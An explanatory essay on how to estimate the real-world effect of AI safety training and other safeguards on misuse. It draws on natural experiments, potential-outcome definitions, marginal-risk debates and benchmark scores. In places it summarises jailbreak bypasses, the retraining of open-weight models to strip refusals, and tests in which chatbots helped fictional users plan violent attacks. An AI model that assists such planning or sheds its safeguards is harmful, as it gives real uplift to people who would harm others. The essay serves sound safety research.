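# Estimating the Real-World Effect of AI Safety Training from Differences Between Released Models

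## Safety training, safeguards and natural experiments

Safety training teaches large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests or limit the help they give. Developers also filter the models' inputs and outputs, monitor users, limit access and ban accounts. Safety training and these other protections together make up a model's safeguards. Their main purpose is to prevent misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause or prepare harm to others, for instance by committing fraud or breaking into computers.

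Nobody has a good measure of how much misuse the safeguards prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of developers' risk management as limited. Differences between models already in use might provide better evidence. Some models refuse far more than others, and their owners change the safeguards on known dates, so researchers could compare misuse between models and before and after each change. Economists and epidemiologists study many policies this way, using what they call natural experiments.

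### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. This training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Safety training then adjusts those weights. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly.

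Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out the version that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used for its model GPT-5. It has two stages. The developer takes a prompt on a sensitive subject, attaches the written policy for that subject and has a model reason about the policy and answer. Another model, acting as judge, throws out the unsafe answers. Training then pairs the surviving answers with the original prompt, minus the policy, so that the model learns to apply a rule it no longer has in front of it. After that the model writes answers of its own, and each earns a reward

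r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 (a severe breach of the policy) to 1 (full compliance with it) and h, also between 0 and 1, scores how helpful the answer is. Dangerous instructions have s = 0 and earn nothing, however useful they would be. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2, while a refusal that adds safe and relevant advice might reach 0.7.

OpenAI rewarded its earlier models for correctly refusing or complying with a request, and the correct choice depended heavily on how the request was worded. Yuan and colleagues asked one of these models, o3, a dry technical question about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic compound remotely, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 refused.

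Jailbreaks are wordings that get around a model's protections. Developers collect them and train the model to resist them, but this adversarial training needs examples of each kind of failure, and attackers keep finding new kinds. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourcing effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### The layers around the model

Safety training changes a model's weights. The other layers of protection operate outside the weights, so a provider can switch them on or off without retraining the model. Filters are the most visible of these layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, reports that filters are now standard for the most capable systems.

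In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and stop the main model from answering when they detect a request about, for example, offensive hacking. An older, less capable model then answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these classifiers removed, and only approved organisations could use it. Anthropic also required all traffic on both versions to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

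Unless the provider tells them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, users can't easily tell whether a filter blocked their request or safety training made the model refuse. These layers also vary with where people use the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of runtime controls, Google puts its own filter for images of child sexual abuse in front of the Anthropic models on its cloud service. OpenAI gives developers a toolkit for building filters with their own rules. The system prompt, the text a provider places before each conversation, can also matter. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's responses to such requests. The same weights can therefore have strong protection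 in one product and weak protection in another, so a study has to name the product as well as the model.

### Closed, open-weight and stripped models

How much of this protection a developer can keep in place depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, people send requests to a provider's computers, and the provider can monitor them, change the model or withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user because the US government had imposed export controls (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. Hosting sites can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that others have saved.

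Once someone downloads a model's weights, the provider's monitoring and account bans no longer apply. The user may add a filter but doesn't have to. The only protections that come with the weights are those the developer built into the model, and of these, only safety training makes it decline requests. Developers can also limit what a model knows, by filtering dangerous material out of its training data or trying to suppress that knowledge later, and these limits also come with the weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies such methods separately as capability limitation. They can be more robust than refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful examples from the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But filtering that much data is expensive and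 error-prone, and it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Refusals, by contrast, are "relatively easy to remove" once the weights are public, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can make a stripped model by retraining the original on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing them. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but running a model that someone else has stripped takes much less skill. The supply of stripped models therefore affects where users go after a refusal.

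This makes the effect of safety training hard to isolate. Researchers can observe it without other safeguards in an unaltered open-weight model, but no provider monitors that model's users. The provider of a closed model can count misuse, but the training there almost always works alongside other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of developers' practice, accordingly treats training and data filtering as one level of protection, and monitoring and access control as another.

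### What tests before release leave out

Developers test a model's safeguards before release, typically by sending it a fixed set of risky requests and grading the answers. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and used both AI graders and human reviewers to judge the results. Such tests measure how a model responds to requests, but not how many people make them, who those people are, what they do with the answers, or what they would have done without them.

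An episode from the summer of 2026 illustrates that test results can be a poor measure of real-world harm. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that demonstrated an attack. A safety test would count this as a failure. Anthropic then tried the task on less capable models, including some from other developers, and they identified the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the bypass gave an attacker little or no uplift, meaning help beyond what other available sources give. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since the Amazon report had preceded the export controls. But the same reasoning applies when a model refuses, because the refusal prevents nothing if the person gets the same answer from another model.

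Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. In one of their examples, developers tuned models to sound warm, and the tuned models made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, despite similar benchmark scores.

Providers' own accounts of misuse close part of the gap. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological programmes, welcomed Anthropic's September 2026 threat report because it documents what people have already tried. But a record of the attempts a provider caught doesn't show what those people did next, or what they would have done with a more permissive model.

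A randomised trial could measure the effect of safeguards directly, but it would be unethical. Researchers would have to randomly give would-be offenders a model either with or without safeguards, then count the crimes each group committed.

### A natural experiment with stolen cars

When a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers look for a situation that resembles one. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside a researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to something. The idea goes back at least to John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London. A more recent case, about car theft, resembles the problem of AI safeguards rather closely.

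The engine immobiliser is a cheap device that prevents thieves from hot-wiring a car. The European Union made it compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998, and in the Netherlands the share of new cars that had one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. To know how much theft the device prevented, we would need to know how often the same cars would have been stolen without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual (what would have happened under different protection), so researchers have to estimate it from other cars.

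Older cars without an immobiliser are a poor comparison group. Cars with the device were younger on average, and age is a confounder because it affects both whether a car has the device and how likely thieves are to take it. Comparing total thefts before and after the rule is no better, because theft had risen steeply in the early 1990s and that rise may have prompted the rule.

The comparison could still work because the rule depended on a car's year of manufacture, regardless of its risk of theft. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, the economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch records on 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to compare cars from before and after the change, adjusting for age, calendar year and model. Manufacturers had made the immobilizer standard in different models in different years, which helped to separate its effect from events that affected all cars at once. The method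 still required the assumption that no other security feature spread just as suddenly, which they supported with figures showing that central locking and car alarms spread more slowly.

They found that the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72 percent. The theft rate of older cars without it was about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, apparently because thieves turned to easier targets, though this estimate is imprecise. That left a net reduction of 46 percent. The later journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net reduction at 40 percent. Looking only at the protected cars would have greatly overstated the benefit.

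### Why released models look promising, and why they may disappoint

AI models offer similar variation. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' approaches to technical safeguards vary widely. Safeguards also change on public dates. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026 with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. On August 7 the company loosened a different filter on the same model, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the number of biology conversations diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its testing. If safeguards matter, some forms of misuse should rise or fall after such dates in ways they do not elsewhere.

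Nobody assigned these differences at random, though, and they usually come with others. Yuan and colleagues point out that o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, training data and overall capability as well as in safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, they built two models meant to differ only in that training, but they used the pair for internal experiments, so it has no record of real-world misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, which removes any confounder inside the model, but their users differ. One serves the general public and the other serves vetted security specialists. Public health researchers call this problem selective exposure, and *Natural Experiments*, an overview of their methods, treats it as a key challenge.

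Comparisons before and after a dated change also have problems. The new filter of July 1 can be compared with only three days of earlier public use, which were followed by a suspension of nearly three weeks. Between June and August, Anthropic also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the model that answers diverted requests, so a comparison across those months would mix the effects of the two changes.

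Confounding can even reverse the apparent effect. Developers put their strongest protections on the models they consider most dangerous, which are also the ones attackers have most to gain from misusing. A raw comparison might therefore show more misuse where safeguards are stronger. Van Ours and Vollaard also had an official record of stolen cars by make, model and year, but no equivalent exists for the misuse of AI.

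Comparisons of released models may still qualify as natural experiments. Craig and colleagues use the term for more than cases where assignment is as good as random, which they regard as one end of a spectrum. But they do require the groups to be otherwise similar, and researchers have to work to find such groups among released models.

In such a study, the researcher first decides whether to estimate the effect on a single request, on misuse through one product, or on misuse by all routes together. The researcher then measures the safeguards and counts the misuse, before comparing different models and comparing one product before and after a change. After that, the researcher has to track refused users who go elsewhere and find another way to handle harms too rare to count.

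## Which effect is being estimated

A safeguard that halves a model's harmful answers does not necessarily halve misuse of that model, and misuse by all routes may fall by much less. So there are several correct answers to how much safety training reduces misuse, depending on what researchers count and what they compare it with.

### Request, product and net effects

Statisticians define an effect in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results the same people would have over the same period with and without a treatment. Here the treatment is a safeguard, and the number in brackets is 1 with the safeguard in place and 0 without it.

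The request effect takes a set of harmful requests as given. If Y is the share of them that obtain harmful help,

request effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

The product effect concerns M, the amount of misuse through one product in some period, such as a month:

product effect = M(1) − M(0).

The net effect concerns T, the amount of misuse by all routes together, including other models, search engines and tools that predate AI:

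net effect = T(1) − T(0).

A negative number means that the safeguard reduces misuse.

Suppose that 1,000 people each send a product one harmful request in a month. Without the safeguard, 600 succeed and 400 fail because the model isn't good enough or they ask badly. With the safeguard, 200 succeed. The request effect is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a fall of 40 percentage points. The product effect is 200 − 600 = −400, a fall of 67 percent. But half of the 400 people the safeguard stopped try another tool, and 60 percent of those, or 120 people, succeed there. Total misuse is then 320 instead of 600, so the net effect is −280, a fall of 47 percent. The Dutch study of car theft found a similar gap between the effect on protected cars and the net effect.

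*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) gives general definitions of direct and indirect effects for cases where treating one unit changes the outcomes of others, which statisticians call interference. If the units are products, the safeguard in the example has a direct effect of −400 on its own product and an indirect effect of +120 on the other tool, which add up to an overall effect of −280.

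How much of the product effect survives depends on m, the share of stopped people who move, and q, the share of those movers whom the other tool serves:

net effect = −400 × (1 − m × q).

| Share who move | Net fall if the other tool serves 60% | Net fall if it serves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 57% | 50% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% |
| 75% | 37% | 17% |
| 100% | 27% | 0% |

So the net effect is zero only if everyone moves and everyone who moves succeeds. If the other tool serves 60 percent of those who move, the safeguard still prevents 160 cases of misuse even when all 400 people move. But persistence can bring the effect close to zero. If all 400 are willing to try up to three such tools, and their chances with each are independent, 94 percent eventually succeed and total misuse falls by only 4 percent. There is little evidence on how many people actually move.

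The percentages also depend on which people we count. The 400 people who fail even without the safeguard may look elsewhere too. If they do so at the same rate, another 120 succeed whether or not the safeguard exists, and total misuse falls from 720 to 440. The safeguard still prevents 280 cases, but that is now a 39 percent fall. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating changes in risk in absolute terms because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

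### People who never ask

A safeguard can also change how many people ask, through deterrence. Some would-be misusers don't try because they expect a refusal, a ban or a report to the police. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses how a provider's ability to trace a text back to the user who generated it would help the police respond more effectively and so discourage further attempts.

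Suppose that without the safeguard 1,250 people would have asked, and 60 percent of them, or 750, would have succeeded. With the safeguard, only 1,000 ask and 200 succeed. The product effect is now −550 rather than −400. The request effect is still 40 points because it compares success rates only on the requests actually made. The provider's records don't include the 250 people who stayed away.

Counting refusals can also overstate the safeguard's effect. With the safeguard in place, 800 of the 1,000 requests fail. If the model refuses all 800, the provider can report 800 refusals, but 400 of the people refused would have got nothing useful even without the safeguard.

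To capture deterrence, researchers have to compare all misuse with and without the safeguard, including any change in the number of people who ask. Risk models built from tests of safeguards often leave out that change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, even though its hypothetical developer bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities, which is likely to deter people. With safety training alone, a misuser risks little more than wasted time. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has even less to fear, since no provider is watching. People who avoid one product may also switch to another, in which case deterrence reduces total misuse by less than it reduces misuse of that product.

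### Which safeguards, and whose

When a product has both safety training and a filter, the effect of the training depends on whether the filter is there. Suppose 200 requests succeed with both, 250 with only the filter, 300 with only the training and 600 with neither. The training stops 300 requests without the filter but only 50 with it. The filter stops 350 without the training and 100 with it. The two stand-alone effects add up to 650, more than the 400 requests stopped when both are used, because the training and the filter stop many of the same requests. Any estimate of the effect of safety training alone should therefore come with a list of the other protections that were running.

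The effect also depends on whether one developer adds the safeguard or all of them do. Suppose two products each receive 1,000 harmful requests, as in the example, and each is the other's alternative. If only one adds the safeguard, total misuse falls by 280. If both add it, the alternative serves only 20 percent of those who move, so 40 people from each product succeed elsewhere instead of 120. Total misuse then falls by 720, from 1,200 to 480, which is considerably more than the 560 expected from doubling the effect of one safeguard. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) calls this comparison between treating every unit and treating none the total treatment effect.

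Existing differences between models mostly show the effect of one developer acting alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found in its tests that safeguards varied greatly by company and by type of harm, so people blocked by one model could switch to another. Adding up estimates from single products would therefore understate what a common standard could achieve.

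### The average misuser and the dangerous one

A count of misuse gives every case the same weight. Suppose that 10 of the 600 successful requests come from a capable criminal group, and that each does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary request. If the safeguard stops 400 ordinary requests and none of the group's, the number of cases falls by 67 percent but the harm by only 25 percent. A safeguard that stopped only the group's requests would hardly change the count but would prevent most of the harm.

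*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four types of actor. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build automated systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to a developer's. An estimate for the average user may change abruptly if a professional team publishes a model with its safety training removed.

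For most fraud or harassment, it is reasonable to estimate the effect on the average misuser, since the total harm comes from many similar cases. But for mass-casualty weapons, nearly all the expected harm comes from a few people, and an average over thousands of careless requests is very weak evidence about the effect on them.

### The marginal-risk argument

Many people in the debate over open-weight models argue that only harm beyond what existing tools allow should count. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea of marginal risk into a method. The analyst names a specific threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that the models add to the risk. The analyst then assesses how easily new defences could offset the added risk, and states the uncertainties. When Kapoor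 and colleagues applied the method in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had such tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of specific people. They expected such judgements to change as models improved.

Marginal risk and the effect of a safeguard are different quantities. Clymer and colleagues distinguish between having no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards and an assistant with them. In the running example, if the product didn't exist, half of the 1,000 people would try the other tool and 300 would succeed. With the product, there are 720 cases of misuse in total without the safeguard and 440 with it. The safeguard therefore prevents 280 cases, but releasing the product with the safeguard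 adds 140 cases compared with not releasing it.

The marginal-risk argument, applied to safeguards, is that a refusal achieves nothing if another equally capable model will answer. Developers have written versions of this argument into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at that time allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change could not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to remain more protective than the other developer.

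Williams and colleagues reply that total misuse would stay the same only under conditions that may not hold. Misusers would have to know about the permissive model and be able to switch to it with little friction. They would also have to gain nothing extra from using two permissive models together, which is unlikely according to the brief. In the formula above, ignorance and friction lower m, the share who move.

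People who do switch may also lose time or money, or get a worse tool. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, found users of cybercrime forums turning to offline models that were generally slower, less useful and demanding to run. To account for these losses, let v be the harm from a success elsewhere relative to the harm from one through the original product. The net effect becomes −400 × (1 − m × q × v). If the 120 people who succeed elsewhere do only half as much harm, v is 0.5 and total harm falls by 57 percent rather than 47. But v can also exceed 1, because a person who moves to a stripped model escapes monitoring and may do more harm with it. If m × q × v exceeds 1, the safeguard increases harm. If the safeguard only delays a crime until after a study ends, the crime will look as if it was prevented.

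Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about AI systems that can design toxins. Some people could get round restrictions by training their own models, but reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still desirable.

Other objections concern the baseline. If each of ten successive models raises the existing risk by 5 percent, every step looks small, but the total rises by 63 percent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this accumulation when developers compare each new model with the most dangerous one already available rather than with a world without modern AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole approach as an "everyone else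 is doing it" excuse that undermines cooperation.

These are good reasons for a company not to set its policy by marginal risk alone, but they don't change the size of the net effect. To estimate that effect, researchers must count what people would do with other tools, as proponents of the marginal-risk argument say. But the proponents are wrong when they infer from the existence of another tool that everyone would find it, use it and do just as much harm.

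### Who needs which effect

A developer deciding whether a filter or a new round of training works mainly needs the product effect, since it controls only its own product. The request effect helps it find weak points. If it wants to relax a safeguard because a competitor has done so, it needs the net effect of acting alone. Even a net effect of zero might not protect it in court. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each one liable.

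A regulator needs to know the net effect of the whole set of safeguards if every developer under its authority adopts them. If its rule covers only closed models, the estimate has to assume that open-weight models remain available as alternatives. The regulator also needs to know the absolute level of misuse, which it can't get by adding up companies' reports of marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use inconsistent baselines, and that shifting baselines can hide a rise in risk across the industry.

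The publisher of an open-weight model can't undo the release, so it needs to estimate how much total misuse would differ if it released the model rather than withholding it. Because users can remove the safety training, Tse and colleagues recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights and comparing that with what existing tools offer.

OpenAI did roughly this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison is evidence about the marginal risk, but it measured what the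 models could do and not how many people would misuse them.

A staged release might supply some of that missing information. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then a provider offered wider access, and the full weights were released last. Before the weights are released, the provider can count attempted misuse and observe how people respond to refusals, although people who want to avoid monitoring may wait for the weights.

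## Measuring how strongly each model is safeguarded

AI safeguards vary in strength, so researchers studying their effect need a numerical measure of that strength for each product. The usual choice is a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the product helps with. If one product helps with 10 percent of the requests and another with 40 percent, researchers can compare that 30-point difference with any difference in misuse.

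The rate depends on which requests the testers send, how often they try and what they count as help. Two tests of how AI systems respond to people planning violence, published in March and July 2026, made these choices differently.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, built by a London non-profit that also tracks attacks in which people used AI. The July pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers sent nearly 2,500 prompts in English and graded one answer to each, with no follow-up questions. The prompts covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation lists. Each request came in three versions, in which the user declared a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

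The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned about the request or appeared to refuse it, then gave the harmful content anyway (hedged compliance). Around a third of all answers gave usable uplift beyond what a web search would easily find.

The same answers can produce quite different scores depending on how they are graded. A grader who counted every answer that opened with a refusal or warning as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 72 percent instead of 57. Counting every answer short of a full refusal as a failure would also mislead, because roughly 10 percent of the answers were not full refusals but still gave no usable help. Tech Against Terrorism similarly says that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating." For a study of misuse, the most relevant of these figures is the share of answers that gave usable help.

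The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. Part of this gap is reasonable, since real researchers ask such questions and a declared wish to hurt people is good evidence of danger. But people who plan harm have little reason to announce it. If half of them declared their purpose and half claimed to be researchers, the models would help with about 30 percent of their requests. If only one in ten declared it, the figure would be about 40 percent. A score should therefore weight the versions of each request by how often misusers use them, which providers are best placed to know.

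Two of the 27 systems were stripped models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two raised the overall share of answers that weren't full refusals by about four percentage points.

Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Among the unaltered models, the ranking did not cleanly separate open from closed, but with only four closed models, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate difference.

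The pilot also had only about 93 answers per model, so a compliance rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Spread over 26 topics, that is three or four answers per model on each topic. This is enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to separate models ranked close together or to measure how well a particular model handles a particular topic.

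### Ten chatbots and a fictional teenager

In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten consumer chatbots. The CCDH published its report, *Killer Apps: How Mainstream AI Chatbots Assist Users Planning Violent Attacks*, in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that they included clues to the user's motives, such as racist language, for the chatbots to pick up on.

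The chatbots assisted in about 75 percent of responses and discouraged violence in about 12 percent. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI in 97 percent of responses, while the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports 61 percent for ChatGPT. Only two chatbots refused more often than not. SOFX, a news site, puts the refusal rates at 68 percent for Claude and 54 percent for Snapchat's My AI. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of tests, so in at least 8 percent it apparently did so without refusing to help. The score again depends on how graders treat mixed answers.

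The CCDH defined help more broadly than Tech Against Terrorism did. In the examples from Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026), the chatbots supplied school maps, politicians' office addresses and the names of knife retailers. A web search would also find most of this information, so a chatbot could have a very high assistance rate in this test but give little uplift. Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

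Four developers clearly had systems in both tests.

| Developer | Terrorism benchmark, July 2026 | CNN and CCDH test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the safest three | Refused 68%, the most of the ten |
| OpenAI | Outside the safest three and lowest four | Assisted in 61% |
| DeepSeek | Unaltered models outside the safest three and lowest four | Assisted in more than half |
| Meta | Unaltered models outside the safest three and lowest four | Assisted in 97%, the second most |

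Both tests put Anthropic first among these four, but two random rankings of four developers would agree on first place a quarter of the time. Meta's results look inconsistent, but its models could be anywhere among the 20 between the named extremes of the terrorism benchmark. That benchmark also covered Meta's Llama models, while the other test covered the Meta AI consumer app. The two tests therefore support treating Claude as relatively well protected against requests about violence, but they don't provide a ranking that a study could apply to other developers or other kinds of misuse.

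### How errors in the score distort the estimate

A study needs to know what protection misusers encountered, in the product they used, during the period in which the researchers counted misuse. A test score only approximates this. If the errors are random, they make the effect of safeguards look smaller than it is. When researchers fit a straight line relating misuse to the score, they will on average find the true slope multiplied by

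λ = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

Suppose that true compliance rates differ between products with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In a test with 93 prompts per model, chance adds errors of about 5 points, so λ = 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9 and the estimated effect is nine tenths of the true one. If the test also used the wrong version, product or topic, the errors might reach 15 points, which would reduce λ to 0.5 and the estimate to half the true effect. Errors that aren't random can bias the estimate in either direction, for instance if some developers train their models on the published test questions.

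Closed models can change without notice, so scores go out of date quickly. By the time the CCDH published its results, Google and OpenAI had newer models, according to Engadget, and Meta and Microsoft told reporters that they had made fixes. The delay was longer for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which tested four chatbots in April 2026 and published in November. By then, all four companies had changed their models or safeguards. Researchers who want to explain misuse in the summer of 2026 can't simply use either set of results. A saved copy of an open-weight model doesn't change, but a company that hosts the model can still change the filters around it.

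The product tested matters as much as the date. Testers often prompt a model through its developer interface, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt and some of its filters. Even within one app, protection can depend on the account. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes a report in which Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that OpenAI's guardrails for teenagers weren't working as promised. Someone who tested only an adult account could not have discovered this. For the same reason, the CCDH's results for 13-year-olds may not apply to adults.

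### One prompt or many

Most tests grade the first answer, but someone misusing a model can ask again. In April 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free ChatGPT account and simulated planning a mass shooting. Over about 20 minutes, ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive advice, and eventually stopped cooperating. A tester would count this conversation as a refusal or as compliance depending on which answer they graded.

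The GAO's investigators also persisted, and within 12 hours they obtained feasible information for planning an attack from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They gave each chatbot one of two scenarios, ran each test once and didn't disclose which chatbot had produced which result, so the test can't be used to rank the four. But it does show that a model with a good score on single prompts, as Claude had, can still fail against skilled and patient people.

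Persistence can also shrink the differences between products. Suppose that one product helps with 5 percent of single attempts and another with 30 percent, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The share of people who get help at least once would then be:

| Attempts | Product with 5% compliance | Product with 30% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% |

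With repeated attempts, a sixfold difference shrinks to less than a tenth. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from refusals, some requests fail however often people try them, and a provider may ban the account. The calculation still shows why a single-prompt score may predict careless misuse fairly well but determined misuse badly.

### Which topics, and who grades the answers

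Developers seem to have prepared their models best for the requests they expected. On the terrorism benchmark, the models refused about 80 percent of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or the acquisition of firearms. An average over all topics would hide these differences. Researchers studying fraud or harassment need scores on requests about that topic.

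Developers' system cards, the documents in which they describe a model's testing, don't provide a consistent measure of safeguards against extremism. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, compared these cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions it as a scenario for adversarial testing. Neither card defines the term, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Even if all three companies published a score for extremism, the scores might measure different things.

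Human graders disagree too, especially about conversations in which the user stops short of asking for help with an attack. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, about the foundation's test of 11 chatbots. The foundation checks both whether a chatbot refuses risky requests for information and whether it endorses or inflames a user's grievances. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it, and the foundation didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where the risk begins. A study that uses such a score should check whether its conclusions change under a stricter or looser rule.

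### Willingness and ability

A chatbot may give no useful help because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer. If a developer makes a model more knowledgeable, the model can give more harmful help even if its compliance rate stays the same.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and ability separately in two open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. For willingness, they counted how often each model complied with dangerous questions, including 283 about biological weapons. For ability, they used harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge, which models rarely refuse. They then multiplied the two:

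effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the biology requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy ranged from about 55 percent in the smallest model to 85 percent in the largest, and stripping barely changed it. The safety training had reduced how often the models complied without removing their knowledge.

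At 95 percent compliance, the product is 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. At 5 percent, it is 0.03 and 0.04, so tests of the original models provide almost no information about how much more dangerous the larger one is once its safeguards are removed. The drop in the product between the two compliance levels is also a rough estimate of the request effect of safety training, about −0.50 in the smallest model and −0.77 in the largest. The effect is about 50 percent larger in the more capable model, even though compliance falls by the same amount in both.

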